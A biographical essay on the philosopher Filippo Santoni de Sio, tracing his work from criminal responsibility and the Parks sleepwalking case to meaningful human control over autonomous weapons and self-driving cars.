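# Filippo Santoni de Sio: a professional biography

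## Turin: philosophy and criminal responsibility, 2002 to 2011

Filippo Santoni de Sio is an Italian philosopher of technology and a full professor in the Philosophy and Ethics group at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. He writes about freedom and responsibility when people act through machines, and is best known for his work on "meaningful human control", the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of what an autonomous system does and morally responsible for it. He came to that subject from the philosophy of criminal law, and his Italian publications in moral and legal philosophy did not deal with technology.

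He received his degree in philosophy from the University of Turin in 2002 and his doctorate in 2008, then held two postdoctoral posts there between 2008 and 2011. He also taught philosophy and history in an Italian high school for two and a half years. According to TU Delft's older staff page, *Dr. Filippo Santoni de Sio*, his doctorate is in moral philosophy, and from that time on he worked on the role of mental capacities, intentions and causation in criminal responsibility. In 2008 he edited *Responsabilità e diritto* ("Responsibility and Law") for the publisher Giuffrè. The author note in *Filippo Santoni de Sio*, from the Italian analytic philosophy journal APhEx, also mentions essays on capacity, will, freedom and causality as philosophers and lawyers use those concepts.

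### Hart's captain

Much of this field starts from H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who published *Punishment and Responsibility* in 1968. Hart made up a short story to separate several senses of the word "responsible". Karin Boxer retells it, with the senses labelled, in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. A ship's captain gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses the ship. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, which concerns the duties that come with a post. He was also causally responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible in this sense. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that his mind worked normally. The courts found him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property,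 and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart called this last sense liability-responsibility.

The doctors' sense, capacity-responsibility, matters most for Santoni de Sio's early work. It means having the mental abilities, such as understanding and self-control, without which a person cannot be held responsible. The legal philosopher Maria Antonietta Foddai, in Lozzi's interview *Una conversazione con Maria Antonietta Foddai*, describes it as the ability to understand what norms mean and to choose, critically and reflectively, whether to follow them. A person is culpable if, in addition, they are open to blame for a wrong because of what they intended, knew or could control. A captain who really was insane might have caused the wreck and failed in his duties without being culpable for either.

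Criminal courts excuse such people on a principle that Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, traces back at least to Aristotle. To be responsible for an action, people need the cognitive capacity to understand the considerations that bear on it and the volitional capacity to control their behaviour. The M'Naghten test of insanity, which English judges laid down in 1843, concerns cognitive capacity. It covers defendants who could not know the nature and quality of what they were doing or, if they knew that, could not know that it was wrong. Hart applied the same principle to carelessness, holding that it is fair to blame people for not stopping to think unless an examination shows that they could not have done so. In practice, though, courts are reluctant to treat impaired capacity as a complete defence and much readier to let it reduce a sentence.

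A much older worry is whether having these capacities is enough for responsibility. Causal determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, no offender could physically have avoided offending exactly when and how they did. Incompatibilists think this would rule out free will, and many think it would also rule out blame. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes, such as brain states or upbringing. Lacey names P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment" as the classic statement of compatibilism. Strawson tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People give up these attitudes towards someone when they learn that the person is a small child or deranged, but not when they learn that actions have causes.

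Hart was also a compatibilist, and an interest in capacities can lead a philosopher to that view. Doctors can investigate whether the captain understood what he was doing, but not whether determinism is true, and if it were, it would be equally true of every defendant. An incompatibilist will reply that the captain may have had a healthy brain and a general capacity for self-control, and may still have been unable to put the bottle down that night.

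### Blame and its effects

Santoni de Sio responded more by disputing the importance of that reply than by refuting it. In *Responsabilità* (2010), a 21-page article in the first issue of APhEx, he sorts the senses of the word somewhat differently from Hart. He keeps role and capacity, leaves out mere causation, and splits liability into having done something blameworthy and having to answer for damage (or benefits) that one's behaviour caused. The split is useful because one often applies without the other. Under strict liability, for example, a person may owe compensation without having done anything blameworthy.

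Santoni de Sio argues that the practice of blame as a whole is morally justified mainly because it reduces unwanted behaviour. Blame can have that effect on people who respond to it whether or not determinism is true, so this general justification does not depend on a metaphysical conception of free will. He observes that many philosophers treat blameworthiness as the central sense of responsibility and hold that only such a conception could justify it, a view he rejects for the practice as a whole.

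Particular verdicts raise metaphysical questions again. A court cannot tell from good effects on behaviour whether a man with a dissociated personality is the same person who committed the crime, whether a sleepwalker's movements are actions, or whether punishing someone for an honest mistake is fair. Santoni de Sio claims that such questions require views about persons, about mind and action, and about justice, and he finds a similar structure in the other senses of responsibility.

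Justifying blame by its effects seems to permit punishing people who could not help what they did, since this might deter others effectively. In *Sorte penale?*, Milazzo raises a version of this objection about the principle of culpability in Italian criminal law, which requires both a mental link between the offender and the offence and a real possibility that the offender could have acted otherwise. Milazzo thinks the free-will debate seems to show that these two requirements cannot both hold. He would still keep the principle, and would not rewrite it to serve prevention, because its whole purpose is to limit what the state may do for the sake of prevention.

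Santoni de Sio has a partial answer, because his account applies fairness to individual verdicts. Hart similarly separated the question of why a society should punish at all from that of whom it may punish, and used fairness to answer the second. But this approach needs a reason for putting fairness first when it conflicts with the purpose of the whole practice, and an appeal to good effects doesn't obviously provide one.

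### *Per colpa di chi*

Santoni de Sio moved to Delft on 1 January 2012, and the book that brings together his Turin work appeared the following year. *Per colpa di chi* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), subtitled "mind, responsibility and law", is 232 pages long and was published by Raffaello Cortina in Milan. It begins with a rediscovery of responsibility around the 1960s, which he credits to Oxford philosophers, above all J. L. Austin. Austin complained that behaviourist psychology had too much influence on ethics, and that philosophers paid too little attention to ordinary language, law and other kinds of psychology. His inquiry into what it is to perform an action led to a theory of action that lawyers could also use. Santoni de Sio draws on the people who developed that theory on the legal side, including Hart, Tony Honoré and Antony Duff.

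A long part of the book concerns defendants whose mental disorders, severe or mild, may make them unfit to bear criminal responsibility. Santoni de Sio treats their responsibility as a question in the philosophy of action. A psychiatrist can report how far a disorder weakened someone's self-control, but how much weakness should excuse a defendant is not a medical question. He therefore argues for a "richer" model of responsibility, which gives less weight to causal determinism and free will and more to the person's capacities and to normative reasons, meaning reasons about what people may fairly demand of one another. He writes that such reasons are often decisive where the facts are not enough for a decision.

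Enrico Cassini, who reviewed the book for a legal-theory journal, was not sure that lawyers needed its argument. He thought its general conclusions were similar to those legal scholars have always held, and that its philosophical apparatus added another layer to what courts and legislators had built from their own experience. He added that a jurist would reach the same result simply by not questioning the axiom underlying most legal systems, that one can attribute acts to a person and hold the person responsible for them.

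Cassini's criticism is fair, but less damaging than it may seem. A philosopher who wants to justify a practice should expect to agree with much of it, and finding the reasons for a rule is different from finding the rule. The criticism is strongest against the book as a reply to sceptics, because anyone who doubts that criminal punishment is ever deserved will not be persuaded by how well the theory fits the criminal courts. A better test is whether the philosophy ever leads to conclusions that lawyers would not welcome.

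### The sleepwalker

On 23 May 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, choked his father-in-law unconscious and killed his mother-in-law with a knife. He then went to the police, badly confused, and told them he thought he had killed someone. He had no discernible motive and no history of violence, according to an article in The Conversation. A court accepted that he had been sleepwalking throughout and acquitted him on the ground of "non-insane automatism".

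Santoni de Sio gave a talk on the case in Milan in April 2014 and developed it into a paper with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci of the University of Copenhagen. In *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017) agree with the acquittal but object to the usual reason for it, that a sleepwalker does not act voluntarily. Hart and others class unconscious movements of this kind with reflexes and epileptic fits. If courts take this view, sleepwalkers have a complete defence, even to offences of negligence and strict liability.

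Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci argue against this by pointing to what Parks managed to do. He pursued a goal through many subordinate steps, handled a car, passed at least four sets of traffic lights, and used his own skill and knowledge of the route, which they argue nobody does by reflex. Nor does his clouded consciousness settle the matter, since people change gear or type a PIN without attending to it, and everyone counts these as voluntary actions. The philosopher Neil Levy had distinguished such local automatism from the global kind, in which the whole person acts automatically, but he also allowed that the same mechanisms may underlie both. Levy also suggested that a sleepwalker may become violent when something interrupts his routine and he takes the interruption for a threat. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci accept that this may explain the stabbing, but they answer that using a knife as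 a knife is still more than an involuntary twitch.

Having concluded that Parks acted, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci set three conditions for blaming him: the agent is a full member of the moral community at the time, the behaviour is something he did rather than something that happened to him, and it has the right causal connection with a bad outcome. Parks meets the causal condition but falls short on the other two, because while asleep he could not respond to moral reasons or to much of what might have stopped him. Most theories would therefore hold that he was not responsible. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci instead borrow David Shoemaker's idea of marginal agency, which covers people who are fit targets for some responses to wrongdoing but not others. Shoemaker had in mind conditions such as depression, psychopathy and autism, and he asked what quality of will each person could show. Parks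 showed no ill will of any kind, but they consider him marginally responsible because he was a competent adult before and after the episode and his own actions caused the death.

On this view, strangers should not resent Parks, and nobody should call him a murderer. His victims' family may justifiably resent him to some degree, and he would be overlooking something if he told them he was as much a victim of bad luck as they were.

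To isolate the features that matter, the paper uses the invented case of Sam Parks, who sleepwalks because of heat and exhaustion, wanders out through an open door and bumps into an elderly passer-by, who falls and dies. Sam's part in the death is almost purely causal, whereas Ken's episode grew out of debts he had illegally tried to cover and a dreaded talk with his in-laws, and it took him to their house. Hart's captain differs from both men because he got drunk while he still had his wits, so his responsibility traces back to that choice. Ken could not have foreseen what he would do in his sleep. The paper also contrasts Ken with toddlers, vicious dogs and intelligent machines. People may disapprove of what these do, but cannot address them morally or expect an answer.

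The argument is weak on voluntariness. The paper first insists that Parks' actions were not involuntary, then concedes that he does not fully meet the condition of voluntary action, and then lets the family appeal to his "voluntary actions" again. It probably treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, but it does not say how much of it resentment requires. One could also accept everything about Ken and Sam and still hold that the family is owed an apology and great tact, but that resentment, however natural, is a mistake. The paper still partly answers Cassini's complaint. It accepts the court's verdict for a different reason, and a lawyer who accepted its account of action would need a new ground for acquitting sleepwalkers.

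### A football book and its date

Santoni de Sio also took up intention in *La partita perfetta* ("The Perfect Match"), a popular book on the philosophy of football written with the legal philosopher Corrado Del Bò. The book almost certainly dates from 2018, after the Turin period, although his Eindhoven profile gives the year as 2008. Tirino (2021), in *(Ri)pensare il calcio*, reviews it as a 2018 book from the Turin publisher UTET, and the book discusses the video assistant referee, which football adopted only in the later 2010s.

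The title refers to the sportswriter Gianni Brera's saying that a match without errors would end nil–nil. Del Bò and Santoni de Sio disagree, partly because some goals are nobody's mistake, such as Marco van Basten's from a tight angle at the 1988 European Championship. The chapter on penalties is closest to Santoni de Sio's academic work, because a referee, like a criminal court, sometimes has to decide whether someone meant to do something. Del Bò and Santoni de Sio doubt that video always helps, because the referee on the pitch takes in more than a viewer at a monitor can, and slow motion sometimes gives a false impression of the tackle.

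## First Delft posts and the theory of meaningful human control, 2012 to 2018

Santoni de Sio went to Delft as a postdoctoral researcher and became assistant professor there in 2015, according to IxTheo's *Santoni de Sio, Filippo*, a library record that cites his Delft staff page of December 2016. His last project in Turin had been about irresistible desires as an excuse, which concerns people with too little self-control. His first work at Delft was about the opposite case, people whose mental capacities are better than normal.

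### Does more capacity bring more responsibility?

The job was part of "Enhancing Responsibility", a project the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded from January 2012 to December 2014. Its subject was cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other means to improve the mental performance of healthy people. Nicole Vincent, a philosopher at Georgia State University, led the project and worked with Santoni de Sio on the philosophy. Imogen Goold of Oxford and Philip Robichaud of Delft ran the legal part. Miles Hewstone and Nadira Faulmüller, both at Oxford, ran the psychological part.

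According to the University of Oxford, the project started from the ordinary idea that responsibility follows mental capacity. Children acquire more responsibilities as they grow up, and people who recover from mental illness regain theirs. If this pattern continues above the normal range, people who enhance themselves might acquire extra responsibilities, and others might blame them for not meeting them. The university also lists practical questions. Do surgeons, pilots and soldiers have a moral or legal duty to enhance themselves? Is it negligent or reckless to refuse? Do people who enhance themselves raise the standard of care, and may the authorities punish those who fall below the higher standard, for example by taking away their licence?

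In *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014) considered whether surgeons and pilots could have a duty to take cognitive enhancers. They argued that if drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate proved safe and effective at preventing mistakes, a court might one day hold that a professional should have taken them, at least in an emergency with no less invasive remedy at hand, though they did not claim that such a duty already existed. Judges would decide such a case mainly by analogy, so Santoni de Sio and his colleagues looked for the analogies a court would probably use.

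One comparison is with antiseptics. When surgeons first cleaned their hands with carbolic acid, nobody knew how well it worked or how risky it was for the user, and only a few research laboratories had it, so ordinary doctors were not expected to use it. Once it was cheap, safe and proven to work, they could no longer refuse. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent admit that the comparison is weakened by the fact that carbolic acid touches only the skin, whereas the drugs act on the brain. They conclude from it only that society may sometimes override professionals' preferences, even about their own bodies, for the sake of patients.

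Their example involving the brain is about drivers. The law already expects people with epilepsy or diabetes who want to drive to take medicine that affects the brain. A liberal state rarely coerces people for their own good, so the justification must be the risk to other road users. In that case, they argue, it matters little whether a drug treats an illness or enhances a healthy person. They also cite 2009 guidance on tired surgeons from the health authority of Queensland, Australia. It suggests up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, about five or six cups of coffee, and lists only price and availability as reasons to prefer caffeine to modafinil.

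The paper acknowledges most of its argument's limits. In 2014 nobody had shown that these drugs reduce fatal errors by surgeons or pilots, and scientists knew too little about their long-term effects. Goold and Hannah Maslen had concluded that surgeons in England and Wales had no legal duty to take them. Even with a better drug, the duty would apply only when a tired surgeon could neither nap nor hand over to a colleague. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent defend the drugs' safety by noting that doctors had prescribed methylphenidate to children with attention disorders for well over two decades. This is weak support, because the children take it for their own benefit, while a surgeon would take it for someone else's.

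The comparison to drivers also has a problem. A driver with epilepsy who dislikes the medicine can stay off the road, but a surgeon alone in an emergency cannot step aside without harming the patient. The surgeon's duty may be stronger for that reason, but the surgeon lacks the choice that makes the driver's duty easy to accept. Moreover, a drug that keeps an exhausted surgeon alert restores an ordinary capacity rather than adding an extraordinary one, so the argument bears more on fatigue than on whether people with unusual capacities have unusual responsibilities.

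### From drugs to robots

With Robichaud and Vincent, Santoni de Sio also developed the "nature-of-activities approach" for deciding where enhancement is acceptable. Goal-directed activities, such as surgery, are done mainly for a result outside the activity, so a drug that makes a cure more likely serves their purpose. In practice-oriented activities, the point lies largely in doing them. A runner in a race wants more than to reach the finish line, so an aid that makes the running easier may defeat the purpose.

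Santoni de Sio and Aimee van Wynsberghe applied this distinction to machines in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (2015). Van Wynsberghe, then at the University of Twente, had already written about the design of care robots. One of their examples is lifting a patient out of bed. This may mean only moving someone safely into a wheelchair, which a robot could do, or it may also be a moment when a nurse makes eye contact, checks the patient's condition and earns the trust that later makes the patient honest about symptoms. They consider both descriptions legitimate and would largely let patients choose, although nursing homes cannot always comply. They warn that institutions under economic pressure may use robots regardless of what patients want.

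In other cases, a nurse and a robot can divide the work. Nurses who collect urine from children on chemotherapy risk contact with toxins that can pass through the skin, and collecting it adds little to their relationship with the child. Van Wynsberghe had proposed a robot that goes to the patient's room, waits for the nurse to confirm that she is there, takes the sample from the toilet and brings it out to her. She then decides whether the robot should take it to the laboratory or do the test itself. The robot does the dangerous part, while the nurse remains responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio later wanted a similar arrangement for much more autonomous machines.

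He moved on to weapons in *Drones and Responsibility* (2016), a collection he edited with Ezio Di Nucci, his co-author on the sleepwalker. It covers criminal liability for war crimes, when states may or even must use drones, how people and machines share agency, and whether drones change the idea of responsibility. In their introduction, the editors discuss Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody can hold a commanding officer responsible for everything an autonomous weapon does, because the officer's orders do not determine its actions. They also describe a different approach that focuses less on blaming engineers afterwards and more on what engineers ought to do beforehand. According to the book's author note, Santoni de Sio was by then also co-founder and secretary of the International Society for Responsible Robotics.

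*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) is for officials who buy robots for armies, police forces and rescue services. The technology centre of the Swiss defence department funded the work and Markus Christen of the University of Zurich led it. Santoni de Sio worked mainly on the chapters about technology and ethics. The officials first decide whether a robot is autonomous enough for the schema to apply, and then whether it was designed to harm people or destroy objects. They rate every robot against one set of criteria and add a second set for weapons. For each criterion, a robot is rated green if it meets it reliably, amber if there is serious doubt, red if it fails, and grey if the criterion is irrelevant. Red ratings don't rule a robot out, however many it gets, but the buyer has to justify more as they increase.

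The chapter on ethics briefly discusses meaningful human control, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 had introduced into the debate about autonomous weapons. It quotes three criteria from an American think tank, which require that operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that their action is lawful, and have proper training on a properly tested weapon. A buyer could not learn from this discussion how much knowledge or training is enough. Christen and colleagues also note that not all of them accept the argument behind the phrase.

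### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

Santoni de Sio tried to define the phrase more exactly with Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft. Van den Hoven had founded NWO's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016, according to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*. He had long written about value-sensitive design, the practice of turning moral values into design requirements before building a technology. Its advocates think that ethics has the most influence while engineers can still change a product, and that engineers can use it only if it is translated into requirements they can design for.

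In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit van den Hoven with the original approach and most of the text on its technical core. Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing. The two begin by observing that governments and campaigners had largely agreed that humans should keep meaningful control of weapons, but did not know which laws or designs this required.

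A popular answer was to keep a human "in the loop", so that the machine cannot act without a person's involvement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that someone can be present and still lack the information or the options to make a difference, for example if the job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. A person can even contribute deliberately to what happens without being able to respond well under the circumstances, or without understanding what the machine can do. Lawmakers also cannot solve the problem just by naming someone to answer for the machine. Strict liability may work this way, but criminal courts usually require knowledge, intention and capacity, so criminal liability for people who lacked them would be unfair and hard to enforce.

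They also argue, as Roorda had, that people can control something from a distance, in time as well as space. Peter Asaro and others had insisted that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda had argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current procedures are sufficient. A commander would have to judge, among other things, a weapon's accuracy, its fitness for the particular battlefield, and the chance that an enemy might tamper with it.

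### Guidance control

Their own account starts from guidance control, which the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in 1998 as the control that moral responsibility requires. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that leads them to act, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

Someone with agoraphobia may recognise a reason to help a person in the street, and see that going out would be safe, but still stay indoors out of fear. Fischer and Ravizza test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by asking how it would behave across a range of situations with strong reasons to act differently, whether or not the person could have brought those situations about. This avoids the dispute over whether Hart's captain could have put the bottle down that night.

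A mechanism is a person's own if the person has taken responsibility for it. Taking responsibility means believing, on good evidence, that one's decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has accepted the coin as a way of deciding and cannot blame it afterwards. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but does so through a mechanism that is not their own.

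Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism through which people act to include autonomous systems, much as some philosophers count tools as part of a person's mind. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a tracking condition and ownership into a tracing condition, and hold that meaningful human control requires both.

### Tracking

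The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For the facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks this fact if both of these statements are true:

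- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

The system must be right both in the actual circumstances and if those circumstances change. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

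Likewise, if the officer's moral reasons changed, perhaps because the people at the target turned out to be civilians, the system's behaviour would have to change too. The reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. For example, a self-driving car should obey a public authority's traffic rules even if its driver interprets them more loosely. Engineers can help a system meet the condition by simplifying its surroundings, for instance by giving separate lanes to cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The case is harder when the relevant reasons do not settle what to do, which *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) presents as a problem for both tracking and tracing.

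A system can be under meaningful human control and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say that the weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are bad, and that she is clearly culpable for the attack.

### Tracing

Drunk drivers are the usual example of tracing. Like Hart's captain, they are responsible because of their earlier choice to drink. With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the user. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that it will let him act as he should, but he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of this. If they failed in their work, responsibility may pass to them. Designers ought to build systems that their users can check.

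The tracing condition requires that a system's actions be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. This person must be in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may justly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Although nobody intends any misuse, the condition is not met because no single person has both kinds of understanding. The result is a responsibility gap, in which it is hard or impossible to hold anyone meaningfully responsible.

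Many companies and armies would fail to meet this demand even without carelessness, because they routinely divide knowledge and authority between departments. They can also check before an accident whether they meet it.

### The white truck

At the start of their paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 crash in which a driver died because his car, in autonomous mode, misidentified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky. They use the crash to introduce the problem, but it is also a good test of their solution.

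On that occasion the car did not track the facts, because the system did not register the truck ahead. The driver, the engineers and the public authority all had an excellent reason for the car to brake, but this reason could not affect the car's behaviour once it had classified the truck as sky. The condition requires only sufficient reliability, so one error does not prove a general failure. It matters more whether the car would have repeatedly missed pale vehicles against a bright sky, as the classifier would have misjudged huskies in the snow. If so, the car was already outside meaningful human control in such conditions, even on days when no truck crossed its path. The theory leaves whoever sets the standard to decide how much reliability is sufficient, which is partly a moral judgement.

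Tracing depends on what people understood. If the driver knew that the car could miss a truck and accepted that he had to watch the road, the crash may trace back to his decision to rely on the car. But if he overestimated how well the car could detect obstacles, while its engineers knew its limits but left supervision to him, the crash may trace back to nobody, as in the case of the programmers and the commanders.

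A warning in the manual would probably not be enough to change this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological research on whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part when required, and for new training and licensing where drivers fall short.

### Whose reasons?

Veluwenkamp (2022), a colleague at Delft, raised a serious objection to the tracking condition. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain and a wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work on a day that stays dry has a motivating reason but no normative one. Later writers on the theory, including Santoni de Sio, had often described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating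 reasons.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe it will satisfy them, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. If a theory of control over machines owes its plausibility to theories that explain control this way, it has to mean the same thing by "reasons". The distinction also matters in practice, because a machine that follows its users' intentions will also follow their mistakes.

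He then argues that the theory is committed to agent-relative reasons, which differ from person to person. If a man should visit a woman in hospital because she is his mother, a stranger does not share his reason. If he should visit her because it would add to the happiness in the world, anyone who could do the same shares that reason, so it is agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Suppose tracking is meant to help identify who is responsible for a harm by showing whose reasons the machine follows. If the utilitarians are right, the designer and the operator have the same reasons, so tracking cannot distinguish between the two people.

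Veluwenkamp offers three solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many versions of consequentialism. They could let machines track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but the theory would then need a new justification because theories of individual responsibility would no longer support it. He prefers the third solution, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing.

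This last proposal would not change the 2018 paper much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons a system should track, and the passages that Veluwenkamp quotes to show that tracking assigns responsibility come from other papers. His point about normative reasons is a bigger problem for them. A commander who orders an unlawful attack has a motive for it but, on balance, no good reason, so a weapon that carries out her wishes arguably fails to track normative reasons. She would then be fully culpable for what a weapon did outside meaningful human control, which is awkward for a theory that ties responsibility to control.

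## Automated driving, Giulio Mecacci and the four responsibility gaps, 2016 to 2021

Santoni de Sio began applying the theory of control he was developing with van den Hoven to cars while they were still working it out. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch transport ministry agency that manages the national roads, had asked TU Delft for advice on the ethics of automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do some or all of the driving. The resulting white paper, *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016), recommended introducing these systems gradually and keeping them under meaningful human control.

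He compared three designs. In partial automation, a person drives some of the time and the car drives the rest. He thought this was safest if the two never shared the task and the car took over only on well-marked, well-mapped motorways. The car's designers and the road's planners would then be responsible for what it did there, and the driver for everything else. He worried more about cars that steer and brake while the driver stands ready to intervene. Drivers may trust such a car too much and fail to step in, or trust it too little and take over when the car would have done better. Even a willing driver may need more time to grasp the situation than the car allows. In supervised automation, trained staff in a control room watch over driverless pods, which at the time ran slowly on separate tracks. He believed people could in principle keep control of fully automated cars too, but that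 this would be very difficult.

His main objection to full automation was to the way companies would achieve it. A car that learns from experience has to make some of its mistakes among real people, and he argued that society should not allow this, just as it does not allow companies to test medicines by selling them. Because no laboratory can reproduce a city, he recommended special testing zones, which several Japanese cities had created. In these zones, robots that have already passed laboratory tests operate among people who know about them, possibly with special insurance against damage. Lawyers and insurers could also use the zones to collect the data they need for setting premiums and standards of care.

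### Whom may a car hit?

The white paper devotes little space to whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone, a puzzle that newspapers liked. Santoni de Sio thought that people who posed it took one distant future for granted and that designers should try to prevent such situations from arising. He still gave an answer in a 2017 article. Since the public and philosophers are both divided on these cases, he looked at how English and American law applies the defence of necessity to people who deliberately cause harm to prevent something worse.

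Courts have mostly refused to reason like a simple utilitarian, who would program the car to cause the fewest deaths. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murdering a companion for food, although they had reason to think he was about to die anyway. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although this was certain to kill the weaker one. But she would soon have died anyway, her sister could not survive while joined to her, and the surgeons had a court's permission.

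Some courts treat necessity as an excuse, which applies to people who do wrong under overwhelming pressure. A programmer who makes the decision at a desk long before the crash cannot claim such pressure, so necessity could help the programmer only as a justification, which makes the act itself lawful.

Santoni de Sio gives several reasons why this would rarely work. First, lives may not be comparable. A computer that knew everyone's age, health and family would solve only the practical part of this problem. More data will not help if lives have no common measure, or if people have a right to life whatever their lives are worth to others. The legal scholar George Christie supplied another reason, which is that other people may help with a justified act and nobody may lawfully resist it. If a car were justified in swerving into a bystander, the bystander's family would have no right to stop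 it. Drivers also owe pedestrians and cyclists special care because, as an English judge put it, cars are "potentially dangerous weapons".

He concludes that a car may, and perhaps must, damage property to save a life. Manufacturers may not program it to hit people who would otherwise not be involved in the accident, even to save more people. The car may not steer towards pedestrians or cyclists when it could hit another vehicle instead, even if they crossed against a red light. It also may not target the sturdiest car because its occupants are more likely to survive, since this would penalise people for buying safe cars. A public authority, preferably an elected one, should decide on any programming that deliberately targets people or vehicles.

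This last rule fits awkwardly with the others. If the right to life forbids a manufacturer to trade one person for five, it is not obvious why a parliament could permit it. The white paper even concedes that a public authority may legitimately burden one group for the public good. The case law also comes from trials of individuals after the event, but a rule for every car of a given model is more like a speed limit, which governments set partly by comparing expected deaths. Santoni de Sio's best reply is that such rules have slow effects that are easy to leave out of the comparison. For example, if automated cars made driving safer and walking more dangerous, people who now walk would have a reason to drive.

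### The Delft driving project

NWO funded a larger project on the subject, "Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems", from 2017 to 2020. Santoni de Sio co-directed it and handled the philosophy, Bart van Arem the traffic engineering and Marjan Hagenzieker the behavioural science. According to TU Delft, they planned to turn the theory into guidelines for engineers and institutions through two case studies, on partial and supervised autonomy. The team also looked at truck platoons, in which automation helps lorries follow one another closely. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a notice from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, the project's partners included Toyota, DAF Trucks and the Dutch authorities that test drivers and approve vehicles.

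Giulio Mecacci, a philosopher in Santoni de Sio's faculty, worked on the project with the engineer Simeon Calvert and with Daniël Heikoop, who studied drivers' behaviour. Mecacci connected the disciplines by writing with the engineers as well as with Santoni de Sio. He co-authored five of the seven journal articles in *Dissemination*, TU Delft's list of the project's publications and talks. He later moved to Radboud University in Nijmegen, but he and Santoni de Sio continued to publish together.

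In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the tracking condition, which had left open whose reasons a system should respond to. They started from a model that traffic psychologists use, John Michon's 1985 division of driving into planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. On this model, someone who only chooses a destination still has a kind of control over the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard of control is too weak, because that person may not understand how the car will carry out the plan. Software can also count as a controller on this model, although nobody can hold it responsible.

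They put reasons on a continuous "proximity scale", ordered by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver's intention to steer right is very close to the car's movement, her plan to go home is further away, and her country's traffic laws are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through closer ones. A single turn of the wheel can serve all of them, so a legislator or a manufacturer may be among a car's controllers without driving it.

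They applied the scale to dual-mode cars, which either a person or software can drive, and returned to the Tesla that drove into a white truck in 2016. The car tracked its driver's closest reasons well, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It did not track his more distant intention to arrive safely. It kept driving while he ignored its warnings, when it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, and its sensors then missed the truck. This analysis is useful to designers because making a car stop for an inattentive driver is much easier than making it recognise every obstacle.

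The scale orders reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour, not by importance. A driver's intention to overtake is closer than the speed limit, but an engineer cannot infer from this which of them the car should follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers still have to make such moral decisions. Because the scale includes intentions and plans as well as values and norms, it is open to Veluwenkamp's later objection that control requires good reasons.

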